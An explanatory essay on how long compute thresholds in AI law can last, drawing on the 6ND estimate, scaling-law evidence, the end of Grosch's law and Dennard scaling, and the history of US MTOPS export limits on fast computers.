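# How durable are scaling regularities as a basis for compute thresholds in AI law?

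## What a compute threshold measures and what it assumes

A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations written into an AI law. A developer who uses more operations than that to train a model takes on extra duties, such as notifying a regulator, testing the model for dangerous abilities or reporting serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, and the main American threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as "a simple decision rule" in which whoever exceeds a fixed value of some quantity gets more scrutiny.

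Such a rule works only while the amount of training computation tracks what the legislature cares about. Legislatures use computation as a proxy for capability, because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable; the computation is not harmful in itself. Computing has had similar regularities before. Some held for years and then stopped, while others kept the same form but changed pace. The United States also set a numerical limit on computing power in its export rules of the 1990s and had to revise it repeatedly. How long the AI thresholds can last depends on which of these cases they resemble.

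### Counting the operations

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. AI law uses FLOP to count work done, whereas FLOP/s, operations per second, measures speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, compares the count to the distance a car has travelled. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), an Nvidia A100 chip running at its peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, a developer would need about 53,000 of these chips to reach 10^25 operations within the week.

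Training compute is the total number of operations that go into training a model. A developer can estimate it from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the average share of that peak they achieved. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) put that share at one half in their worked examples. The other method starts from the model:

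C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens (the words and fragments of words it learns from). The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Predicting the next token takes about two operations, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameters afterward takes about four more.

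Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is convenient for the arithmetic because the company published both inputs. It is a 2024 model, long since overtaken. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, so

C ≈ 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP,

which matches Meta's own figure. The model lies at nearly four times the European line and a little over a third of the American one.

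The formula suits dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only part of the network, so for them N must count only the active parameters. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, includes the example of Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion per token. For training on 17 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would give about 4 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model above the European threshold.

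Mistakes of that size are avoidable, and ordinary measurement error is unlikely to be the reason a threshold fails. The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, found that the hardware method and the parameter method differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The training compute of notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, so a factor of 1.4 equals about three months of growth.

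### The chain from compute to risk

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) identifies three assumptions behind the European threshold: that someone can reliably measure or report training compute, that the threshold separates riskier models from less risky ones, and that it will continue to do so. The last two depend on a chain of inference described by Heim and Koessler, in which compute predicts error, error predicts capability, and capability predicts risk. Each correlation is imperfect and the uncertainty accumulates along the chain, so they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk", though they defend its use.

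The link from compute to error is the strongest. Error here means loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from a model's size, training data or training compute. Each formula holds for a particular model design, training method and split of the compute budget between a larger model and more data. OpenAI researchers published a neural scaling law for this link in 2020, and DeepMind corrected it in 2022. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods or data that yield the same capability with less compute, also affects this link because it shifts the whole curve relating compute to loss.

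Capability, meaning success at actual tasks, is harder to predict than loss, because a steady fall in loss need not bring a steady rise in success. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, for instance, scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when scores jumped. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with falling loss on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest, performance got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, or showed too much noise or too little trend to extrapolate. Trends also varied with the experimental set-up. A test of common-sense questions gave a clean trend in one research group's set-up and an erratic one in another's, although both groups trained on some of the same text collections.

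These results count heavily against forecasting a particular ability from a particular loss, but less against a threshold, which only requires that models above it be more capable, as a group, than models below it. Even this looser relation depends on training data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) gives the name "perplexity-capability correspondence" to a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that loss corresponds to capability across changes of scale and design as long as the training data stays the same. A legal threshold has to compare models from rival companies, which do not train on the same data.

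The best evidence on the looser relation links compute directly to test scores, without using loss as an intermediate step. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, related the scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to training compute, release period and developer. Compute accounted for 32% of the variation in scores across all the models, and for 80–90% of the performance of the best models in each period. The first figure describes the spread across models, while the second is a share of a top model's own score. They estimate that a tenfold increase in compute, the gap between the European and American thresholds, multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, enough to raise a score of 50% to about 69%. Yet even after they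 allowed for developer and date, some models used compute 41 times as efficiently as others. A compute threshold can therefore identify the most capable models of the day fairly well, but it is a poor guide to how the models below them rank.

Counted compute is a less reliable guide to capability for reasoning models, which work through long intermediate steps before answering. Part of their ability comes from post-training, the stages after the first large pass over text, and part comes from inference compute, the operations a finished model uses when it answers.

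The link from capability to risk is the loosest, because much of the risk depends on factors outside the model. Heim and Koessler mention the number and skill of people who would misuse it, whether it helps attackers more than defenders, and how well society can absorb an attack or a failure. Any of these can change while the model stays the same. A model can also be dangerous without general capability. MegaSyn, a specialised tool for drug discovery, produced tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules in under six hours once researchers reversed its objective, and tools of this kind need far less compute than a large language model. The old American export limits are relevant to this link because they inferred military usefulness directly from a computer's speed, without a theory of error or capability to connect the two.

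Two older regularities, Grosch's law and Dennard scaling, described how much computing a given amount of money or electrical power would provide. They bear on who can reach a compute threshold and how soon, but they don't indicate what a model above it can do.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

Because compute is only loosely linked to risk, its appeal as a threshold is mostly practical. It is a single number that companies can calculate from records they already keep. Test results vary with the choice of test and even with small changes in the wording of a question, and a company could train a model to score low on a test that triggers regulation. Cutting training compute to stay under a threshold normally makes the model less capable too. Cloud providers, who bill by the hour of chip use, could check a declared figure without seeing the model.

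Just as important, developers can estimate the total compute of a large training run before it ends, and usually before it begins, because they plan these runs in detail. Nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists, but with an early compute estimate, a regulator can learn about the model in time to ask for better security during training.

A compute threshold also exempts small developers without the law having to define them. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a 10^25 run costs about $7 million and for a 10^26 run about $70 million, assuming what they acknowledge is a low rental price for chips and excluding salaries and experiments. Few universities or start-ups spend that much on one model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likewise argues that the regulatory burden would be light because only a few companies could carry out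 frontier training runs, and each did so once or twice a year.

The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that training compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", but calls a criterion that includes it the most suitable approach "at present". Heim and Koessler would use compute as a first filter to select models for closer examination. Critics doubt that compute is good enough even for this initial filtering.

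### Three ways a threshold ages

A threshold is over-inclusive if it covers models it was not meant to cover, and under-inclusive if it misses models it was meant to cover. Every fixed threshold makes both errors to some degree from the day it takes effect, because risk varies continuously and the threshold is a single cutoff. As the threshold ages, one error or the other grows.

As hardware gets cheaper and budgets grow, ordinary models come to exceed a fixed compute threshold. In mid-2024 Heim and Koessler placed the frontier between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, so a handful of existing models exceeded the European threshold and probably none exceeded the American one. With training compute growing four-fold a year, the frontier crosses a tenfold range in about 20 months. Cheaper chips alone would take seven years to allow the same increase on a fixed budget, because the computation that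 a dollar buys on AI chips has doubled about every 2.1 years. At first, then, models cross a threshold mostly because developers buy more chips, and later cheaper chips allow smaller firms to cross it too. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that two models had passed the lower level of 10^23 FLOP in 2017, and more than 200 had done so when the article appeared.

As hardware gets cheaper, more models cross a fixed compute threshold. Whether the threshold then covers too many models depends on its purpose. If the legislature wanted to cover only the most advanced models of the day, a threshold that also covers last year's models is too low, and the regulator should raise it. If it wanted to cover every model above some level of danger, cheaper hardware doesn't change how dangerous those models are. The difficulty in that case is the regulator's workload, because more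 companies now reach that level.

Better methods have the opposite effect, bringing dangerous capability below the threshold. Mertens and colleagues found that, among the major developers in their data, the compute needed for a fixed, modest score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold in about two years. A threshold that was right for a given capability at the start of such a period is far too high by the end, and so becomes under-inclusive. The natural fix is to lower it, but growing budgets call for raising it, and a regulator with a single number to adjust cannot do both.

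Changes in how models are built can also make a compute count measure the wrong thing. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B took about 1% as much compute as its first training stage, so a count that ignored fine-tuning would have missed very little. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025, they estimate that the share of post-training was about 20%. A law can count post-training compute, but inference compute is harder to include because it is used after release and the amount depends on the user. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys existing rules and finds that every regime it covers attaches duties to training compute and none attaches any to inference compute. A training threshold may therefore miss a model trained with modest compute that becomes dangerous when given enough inference compute, and may catch a heavily trained model that is not dangerous.

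These forms of ageing differ in whether the underlying regularity has failed or only changed its rate, and a little notation makes the difference plain. Suppose capability K depends on training compute C and on a multiplier a for the quality of methods, equal to 1 in the year of the law:

K = f(aC)

The product aC is effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for how much better today's methods are than those of a base year. A legislature that wants to catch capability K* sets its threshold at C*, the value for which f(C*) = K*. As methods improve, the threshold needed to catch the same capability becomes C*/a. If a doubles every year, the threshold has to halve every year. If a starts doubling every six months, halving the threshold once a year is too slow, but the regularity still holds, and resetting the threshold or reviewing it more often will fix the rule.

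Now let capability depend as well on inference compute, I, which the law does not count:

K = f(aC, I)

No single value of C corresponds to K* any longer, because a model with little training compute may reach K* by using a lot of compute at inference, while one with more training compute may fall short if it uses little at inference. Raising or lowering the threshold only reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. The law needs a second quantity alongside C or a different one in its place. A similar problem arises when f changes shape beyond the range researchers have observed, so that the formula that fits one part of the curve does not fit the rest. Lourie and colleagues, following earlier work, call this a structural break.

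It is hard to tell a change of rate from a failure while it is happening, because both first appear as a few models that do better than their compute would suggest. Heim and Koessler expected in 2024 that any weakening of the link between training compute and risk would come gradually, "over an extended period". A year later, Heim and three co-authors reported in the Joint Research Centre study that the correlation between first-stage training compute and capabilities had already weakened. They added that they would probably not have foreseen so large a shift of compute into post-training if they had done the analysis a year earlier.

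## Grosch's law and Dennard scaling: two hardware rules that held and then failed

Computer buyers used Grosch's law, which related a machine's computing power to its price, from the 1950s into the 1980s. Chip makers relied on Dennard scaling, which related a transistor's size to the electricity it consumes, from the 1970s until the mid-2000s. Neither rule holds today. Engineers foresaw the end of Dennard scaling decades in advance, but researchers still disagreed about Grosch's law a few years before the machines it described lost their market.

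### Power as the square of price

Herb Grosch, an early specialist in scientific computing, stated the law in a 1953 paper. Derek Jones, who writes the blog The Shape of Code, quotes the passage in *Early research on economies of scale for computer systems* (2025). A multiplication on a desk calculator had once cost a cent and by then cost about four. A large electronic machine could do a million in an hour for $400, or 25 for a cent. Grosch concluded that economy grows only as the square root of speed: to make a calculation ten times as cheap, one has to do it a hundred times as fast. People usually state the rule the other way round:

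computing power = constant × price²

Suppose machine A rents for $1,000 a month and machine B for $2,000. Under Grosch's law, B does four times as much work as A, so each operation on B costs half as much. Two copies of A would also rent for $2,000 but do half as much work as B.

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, used this reasoning to argue against machines with several processors. In *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* (1967), he estimated that two processors sharing a memory would need 2.2 times the hardware of one and deliver 1.8 times the performance. A single machine with twice the hardware should deliver four times the performance, if designers could find a way to use the extra hardware.

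Amdahl's evidence for the square law came from Kenneth Knight's *Changes in Computer Performance* (1966), which rated 225 computers introduced between 1944 and 1963. The rating combined calculating speed, time lost waiting for input and output, and memory size. To weight the different kinds of instruction, Knight traced about 15 million operations from more than 100 scientific problems, and over a million from nine business programs. No measurement of the value of memory was available, so Knight asked 43 engineers, programmers and other specialists for their opinion. Knight found that computing power rose roughly as the square of system cost in any one year, and that the number of operations a dollar bought grew by 81% a year for scientific work and 87% for commercial work between 1950 and 1962.

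Half a century later, Jones refitted Knight's data in *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* (2016). An exponent of 2 would match Grosch's law. For commercial work on machines up to 1961, Knight had obtained 2.18 and Jones obtained 2.38. For scientific work, Knight had obtained 1.92 and Jones obtained 3.56. Jones could not get a lower figure and suspected that one of them had made a big mistake. For 63 machines from 1963–67, Jones's exponents were about 2.9, and Knight's were 2.5 and 3.1. Jones concluded that the law had broken down by 1963, if it ever held for scientific work.

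This breakdown favoured large machines. With an exponent of 2.9, doubling the price buys about 7.5 times the power instead of four times, so price still separated powerful computers from weak ones, and more sharply than Grosch had supposed. Even the early agreement with the square law was partly luck, because Knight fitted a single curve across many years, and Jones found that individual years do not come close to it.

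Grosch's law may also have held partly because sellers priced by it. In Computerwoche's *Grosch's Law Revisited*, Grosch acknowledged that manufacturers had used the rule to set prices, which made it partly a "self-fulfilling prophecy". Such a regularity can end when a competitor prices differently, even if the technology stays the same.

### How small machines ended the law

By the 1970s buyers could choose a minicomputer, which was far smaller and cheaper than the mainframes in Knight's sample. Grosch defended his law by arguing that a fast $5,000 processor soon runs out of work without other equipment, and that adding disks, memory, printers and software brings the price of the whole system back up towards what the law predicts.

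Tests in the 1980s gave this defence mixed support. Ein-Dor (1985), in *Grosch's law re-revisited*, found that the law held within groups of computers of similar size and power but not between groups. *Comments on "Grosch's law re-revisited"* (1986) reported a different slope for each class of computer, an additional effect of IBM compatibility, and no sign that the law still applied to minicomputers. Haim Mendelson's *Economies of scale in computing* (1987) found only constant returns to scale, meaning that twice the money bought twice the power. In *Grosch's Law* (1988), a letter to the journal that had published Mendelson's article, an economist replied that Mendelson had assumed constant returns from the start, so his result was almost guaranteed.

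The dispute was never clearly settled. Jones considers the public data after Knight's too sparse for reliable analysis, and by the early 1990s the microprocessor had displaced both mainframes and minicomputers. Even so, Ein-Dor's result was a problem for anyone using price as a proxy for power, because a law that holds only within classes cannot be used to rank a cheap machine of one class against an expensive machine of another.

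A microprocessor puts a whole processor on one chip, and its maker can spread the cost of design and tooling over every copy. Flamm (2018) reports in *Measuring Moore's Law* that Intel shipped 100 million processors in a single quarter of 2014, while one set of the masks used to print circuits onto silicon cost $10 million to $18 million for the newest chips at the time. Economies of scale had come to depend on the number of chips produced rather than the size of the machine. The cheapest computing now came from chips that millions of people bought, and buyers who needed more computing power could cluster cheap computers together.

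### Dennard scaling, step by step

Microprocessors improved so quickly partly because of a design method from IBM. A transistor is a switch. A thin insulator separates one terminal, the gate, from the silicon, and a voltage on the gate lets current flow between two other terminals. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues worked out how to shrink this switch without changing how it behaves in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (1974). Let k be the shrink factor, so that k = 2 halves every length.

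1. Voltage. Designers divide every length by k, and the voltage by k too. The electric field inside the transistor is voltage divided by distance, so it stays the same. They also raise the concentration of impurities in the silicon by k.
2. Capacitance, the charge the gate stores per volt. It is proportional to the gate's area divided by the thickness of the insulator. Area falls by k² and thickness by k, so capacitance c falls by k.
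3. Frequency. The time a transistor takes to switch is proportional to cV/I, where V is voltage and I is current. All three fall by k, so the switching time falls by k as well, and the frequency f can rise by k.
4. Power. A transistor that switches f times a second consumes power of about cV²f. This changes by (1/k) × (1/k²) × k, which is 1/k².
5. Area. Each transistor takes up 1/k² of its former area, so k² times as many fit on the chip. Each uses 1/k² of the power, and power per unit area does not change.

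Each new chip generation typically cut lengths by 30%, so k was about 1.4. The new chip had twice as many transistors, ran them about 1.4 times as fast, and gave off no more heat than the old one. Dennard and colleagues tested the principle with k = 5 by making transistors with insulators 1,000 and 200 ångströms thick (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). When they divided the voltage and current scales by five, the measured curves of the two devices nearly coincided.

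Manufacturers followed the recipe loosely. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues (2005), in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, report that chips stayed at 5 volts from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, because switching to a type of circuit that used less power had made it unnecessary to lower the voltage. Voltage then fell in step with size for roughly a decade. Even so, power per unit area rose 30-fold, mainly because designers doubled clock frequency with each generation when the recipe allowed a factor of 1.4. This increase used up power headroom that smaller transistors alone could not restore.

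### The floor on voltage

The recipe failed at its first step, the reduction in voltage. A transistor turns on when its gate voltage passes the threshold voltage. Below that level a little current still leaks through, and the leakage grows exponentially as the threshold voltage falls. The rate of growth depends on temperature, which designers cannot scale down with the transistor. According to *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006), lowering the threshold voltage by about 100 millivolts at high operating temperature increases leakage tenfold.

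The supply voltage has to stay well above the threshold voltage for a transistor to switch fast, so when the threshold voltage could not keep falling, the supply voltage couldn't either. By the 90-nanometre generation, high-performance chips ran at 1 to 1.2 volts, and leakage was a significant part of their power. Dennard, Cai and Kumar calculated that lowering both voltages again would raise total power for the same performance. The insulator under the gate had also reached a limit. According to Jones (*Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law*, The Shape of Code, 2026), it leaked significantly once it was less than seven atoms thick. Manufacturers solved that problem in 2007 with a new insulating material, but this did not remove the limit on lowering the voltage.

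The table compares the original recipe with a shrink at constant voltage, on the assumption that speed still rises by k.

| Quantity | Voltage falls by k | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | 1/k | 1/k |
| Frequency | k | k |
| Power per transistor | 1/k² | 1 |
| Transistors per unit area | k² | k² |
| Power per unit area | 1 | k² |

With k at 1.4, heat per unit area doubles in every generation. Even if designers gave up the increase in frequency, power per unit area would still grow by a factor of k. Clock speeds stalled in 2003 and 2004. Flamm notes that for many years Intel sold nothing faster than 4 gigahertz (4 billion clock cycles a second), and that from mid-2004 the company stopped using clock speed as the main way to distinguish its processors. On standard tests that run one program at a time, the performance of Intel's desktop chips grew by 58% to 64% a year in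 the late 1990s, but by only 17% to 25% a year from 2005 to 2016.

Designers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on each chip. As Horowitz and colleagues explain, two units at half speed can match one at full speed while using less power, because slower circuits need less energy for each operation. Dennard, Cai and Kumar projected that two further generations, with a modest cut in voltage, would let a chip hold four times as many processors, each about 32% faster, at the same total power.

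The gain from adding cores depends on how much of the work can be divided among them. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast, a limit now known as Amdahl's law. In 1967, Amdahl defended the single large processor on two grounds, Grosch's law and the difficulty of dividing work. Grosch's law later failed. Work was still hard to divide, but heat had ruled out the alternative of a faster single processor.

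Engineers had anticipated all of this. The 1974 paper already warned that leakage below the threshold voltage "does not scale as desired". *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, a research note posted to an online forum, traces the later warnings. Davari, Dennard and Shahidi judged in 1995 that leakage would remain manageable until 2004. The industry's 1999 roadmap described a "Red Brick Wall" of problems without known solutions that could block further shrinking by 2005, and the 2001 edition moved that date up to as early as 2003. Nobody could say which workarounds would succeed, but engineers could foresee the problems because they knew the physical mechanism behind Dennard scaling. Grosch's law was fitted to observed prices, with no comparable theory to predict when it would fail.

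### Moore's law and the evidence of a slowdown

Moore's law, which people often confuse with Dennard scaling, concerns the number of components on a chip and implies nothing by itself about speed or power. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, forecast in 1965 that the number would double every year for ten years. According to the Computer History Museum, he based the forecast on five data points. In 1975, after reviewing the record and adding newer products, he lengthened the future doubling time to two years. Only the rate changed, so a rule based on Moore's law would have needed just a new number.

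Transistors kept shrinking with the new insulator after Dennard scaling failed, and Jones dates the slowdown in shrinking to about 2014, a decade after clock speeds stalled. One drawback was that chips could no longer run all their cores at full speed at once. Jones calls Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law because chips packed with ever more transistors would otherwise overheat, but that claim is too strong for those years, since transistors continued to shrink without it.

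Flamm looked for a slowdown in costs and prices. The cost of a transistor is the cost of processing silicon per unit area multiplied by the area the transistor occupies. If processing costs stay level and the transistor's area halves every three years, its cost falls by 21% a year. When manufacturers moved to a two-year cycle in the mid-1990s, the expected annual fall rose to almost 30%. That cycle ended in 2014, and Intel's next step took about four years.

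Prices followed a similar course. Korean export prices for DRAM, the standard computer memory chip, fell 38% a year between 2005 and 2011, then rose about 2% a year until 2016. The official American price index for microprocessors, which had fallen by about half every year in the late 1990s, fell only 3% a year from 2011 to early 2015. Several companies that outsource their chip manufacturing complained that the newest generation no longer lowered their cost per transistor at the usual rate, or at all.

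The contrary evidence comes mostly from Intel. In figures it presented to investors in 2015, the cost per transistor had fallen by 12% to 18% a year in the 2000s and was now falling faster. In its 2012 figures, the decline had instead slowed from about 30% early in the 2000s to 18%. Flamm suspects that Intel had replaced the measured density of transistors on real chips with a theoretical one. Intel may also have been a real exception, because its huge volumes made the rising cost of masks easier to absorb.

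The economists Byrne, Oliner and Sichel raised a second challenge. They argued that after 2006 Intel kept its list prices steady and gave private discounts on older chips, so list prices did not reflect the true decline. Using only newly introduced models, they found that quality-adjusted prices fell by about 40% a year both before and after 2008. Flamm checked 1,580 monthly retail prices for 163 Intel processors and found that their relationship to list prices did not change after 2006. He concedes that retail prices cannot establish what large computer makers paid under contract. The evidence for a slowdown is therefore strongest for memory chips, whose prices do not depend on Intel's practices, while the size of the slowdown in microprocessors is less certain.

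The disagreement matters for any fixed limit on computing. If prices fall by 40% a year, the same computing becomes ten times cheaper in four and a half years. At 3% a year, that takes about 75 years. AI chips, with their doubling time of 2.1 years, are much closer to the faster rate.

### What a limit in price or clock speed would have caught

None of these studies covers how a legal limit would have fared, so the answers here are inferences from their figures. The first hypothetical is a law imposing duties on any computer that cost more than $1 million, passed in 1985, when Ein-Dor found that Grosch's law no longer held between classes of computer. Moravec (1998), in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, estimated that the computing power $1,000 buys grew a thousandfold every 20 years, speeding up to a thousandfold every ten. At the slower rate, the power of a million-dollar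 machine of 1985 would have cost about $180,000 by 1990 and $32,000 by 1995. At the faster rate, it would have cost $32,000 and then $1,000. On either estimate, the law would have missed most machines as powerful as those it was written for, while still covering any system that cost over $1 million mainly because of its disks and printers.

Falling prices would have eroded such a limit even while Grosch's law held, as Knight's 81% a year shows, but a legislature could have responded by lowering the figure. No new figure could have fixed the problem created by the end of Grosch's law. Under that law, a buyer who avoided the limit by purchasing ten machines at $100,000 each would have ended up with a tenth of the power of one million-dollar machine. With constant returns, the ten small machines together match the large one, so the buyer can avoid the limit for the same money and only has to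 divide the work. The steeper exponents that Jones found for the 1960s would have made evasion more expensive and the limit more secure.

Suppose a 2004 law had covered processors faster than 4 gigahertz because lawmakers expected clock speeds to keep rising. In 2009 it would have covered almost no desktop processors, although the best ones had several cores and ran a single program two to three times as fast as in 2004. By 2014 single-program performance had grown five- to nine-fold, and the law would have covered a few specialised chips, such as a 2012 IBM mainframe processor that reached 5.5 gigahertz with advanced cooling. Lowering the limit to 3 gigahertz would have covered ordinary office computers as well as powerful ones, because clock speed no longer distinguished the two.

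A limit on total operations per second would have lasted longer than a limit on clock speed, because adding cores raises total operations per second without raising clock speed. It would still have needed regular increases to avoid covering ordinary computers.

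## The export limits on fast computers, 1990s to 2006

From the early 1990s, US exporters needed a government licence to sell computers above a certain speed, measured in total operations per second, to countries such as China and Russia. The government restricted these sales because fast computers have military as well as civilian uses. Presidents raised the limit seven times between 1994 and 2002, and in 2006 the government replaced the unit used to measure speed. These limits are the closest legal precedent for an AI compute threshold, because they also used a count of arithmetic operations to stand for a danger that nobody could measure directly.

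### Calculating the rating

The limits were set in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The Commerce Department, which issued the export licences, began using this unit in 1991. *Computers* (1994), a rule from the department's Bureau of Export Administration, which ran the controls, gives the calculation in three steps.

1. Calculating rate. The exporter takes each computing element, typically an arithmetic unit inside a processor, and works out its rate from the time it needs for basic operations. For an element that handles only whole numbers, the rate is 1/(3t), where t is the time of one addition in microseconds. An addition time of 0.01 microseconds gives a rate of about 33 million operations a second.
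2. Word length. The exporter adjusts this rate for the number of bits the element handles at once.
3. Combination. The exporter combines the elements that share a memory, and then combines those groups with each other. Elements that only run disks, displays or communications do not count.

The rating was theoretical because it came from a machine's specifications and not from running a program, so an exporter could work it out before a sale, much as an AI developer can estimate training compute before a training run. But it left out much of what makes a computer fast. According to *Export Controls* (2000), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, the rating depended mainly on a processor's clock speed and ignored how quickly data reached the processor from memory or from other processors.

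Officials, industry representatives and academics who met in December 1997 found that a computer's actual performance could differ from its rating in MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) by a factor of two. They still considered MTOPS good enough for a single computing element, but advised the government to re-examine any such measure every two years.

### Country tiers and the fall in licences

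In January 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. Sales to tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence. Tier 2, which included countries in Latin America, Africa, Asia and Eastern Europe, had a limit of 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3 had 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel, with limits of 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones. Sales to tier 4 countries, such as Iran, Iraq and Libya, were practically impossible.

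Licence applications fell from 459 in fiscal 1995 to 125 in fiscal 1997, and Commerce's approvals fell from 395 to 42, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998). GAO cautioned that the higher limits might not explain the whole change. Between January 1996 and September 1997, American companies sold 77 high-performance computers to China and 19 to India without individual licences.

Because tier 3 had two limits, sellers had to judge whether a buyer was civilian or military, which was especially hard in China. Some machines went to the wrong buyers. A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory obtained IBM computers, and in 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to export violations and was fined $8.5 million.

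By then Congress had required exporters, in its defence act for fiscal 1998, to notify Commerce before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. Government agencies had ten days to object. In *High Performance Computer Export Controls*, testimony for GAO, Westin (2001) counted 3,764 completed notifications between February 1998 and September 2000. Commerce asked for a licence application in 204 cases, and 165 of those applications did not lead to a licence. Commerce returned most of the 165, some because of concerns about the buyer and others because information was missing. A low notification level thus let the government look at many sales while stopping about 4% of them.

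### What the number stood for

The 1996 limits came largely from a Stanford University study that the Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned. The study concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already impossible to control and that those of 7,000 MTOPS would become so by 1997. It also found that many American national security programs used computers at about 7,000 MTOPS, or at 10,000 and above.

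*Export Controls* (Johnson, 2000), testimony for GAO, listed military uses by computer speed, drawing on this study and its 1998 successor. Engineers had designed the Joint Strike Fighter on machines of 4,000 to 6,000 MTOPS. Simulations of nuclear blasts ran at roughly 10,000 to 21,000 MTOPS, and submarine design started at about 21,000. Processing signals from several lines of underwater sensors towed behind a ship took about 120,000.

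These figures showed which computers Americans had used, which may have been faster than the work required. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006), a report for Congress, mentions that engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, on a supercomputer of 958 MTOPS. The 1998 study warned that MTOPS gave only a rough indication of what an application needed. Defense officials later told GAO that people use whatever computing power they have, and solve their problems faster when they have more.

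The danger also depended on who owned the computer. The Department of Energy concluded in 1998 that fast machines would help China's nuclear program most, particularly if a ban on nuclear testing took effect, because simulations need data from real tests. Russia had less to gain because it had already tested so much. A country just starting a nuclear program could probably build only simple weapons, and personal computers were enough to design those. The tiers reflected some of these differences, but they put China, Russia and India under the same limits.

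### Seven increases in eight years

The table's figures come from GAO, the 1994 rule, and McLoughlin and Fergusson. The first two rows give the government's definition of a supercomputer, though exporters at that time needed licences for much slower machines if the buyer was in China. The rows from 1996 on give the limits for tier 3.

| Date | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) | Increase for civilian buyers | Basis for the figure |
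|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 195 | 195 | | Definition dating from 1992 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 7.7-fold | Agreement with Japan |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 | 4.7-fold | Machines expected to be widely available by 1997 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 | 1.8-fold | Computers with four and eight Pentium chips, expected by July 2000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 | 1.6-fold | Mass-market processors expected within six months |
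| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | 1.4-fold | An eight-processor computer of 26,000 MTOPS, expected in early 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | 3.0-fold | Linked computers expected by the end of 2001 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | 2.2-fold | Servers with 32 Itanium chips, expected in early 2002 |
| February 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | 0.75 weighted teraflops | New unit | Computing capacity available abroad |

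The seven increases in the MTOPS limit came 16 months apart on average, but three and a half years passed between the 1996 and 1999 increases, and the last four followed at intervals of about seven months. After January 2002 the limit did not change for four years.

The limit rose 974-fold, from 195 to 190,000 MTOPS, or about 2.4-fold a year. Much of that rise came from the first increase, to 1,500 MTOPS in February 1994. After that, the limit grew about 1.85-fold a year, and each increase slightly more than doubled it on average. If training compute grows four-fold a year, an AI threshold would need an increase of that size every seven months to keep pace.

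Even the procedure for changing the limit was sometimes too slow. The August 2000 decision also raised the notification level to 28,000 MTOPS, but Congress had imposed a waiting period, according to *High Performance Computers* (2002), a chapter in a Commerce report on export controls. The new level took effect on 26 February 2001, when the licence limit had already been 85,000 for more than six weeks. The notification level rose to 85,000 on 20 March, after 22 days at 28,000.

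By 2004, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, four to eight times the speed that had defined a supercomputer ten years earlier.

### Linked machines

Faster chips made the limit out of date, but clustering was a more serious problem. A cluster is a network of ordinary computers that work on one problem together. In December 2000 GAO concluded that controls on individual machines were ineffective because a country could buy many computers below the limit and link them. The limit for China and Russia was then 28,000 MTOPS. A Commerce advisory committee had reported in May 1999 that clusters of readily available parts reached about 70,000 MTOPS, and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, had confirmed this in February 2000.

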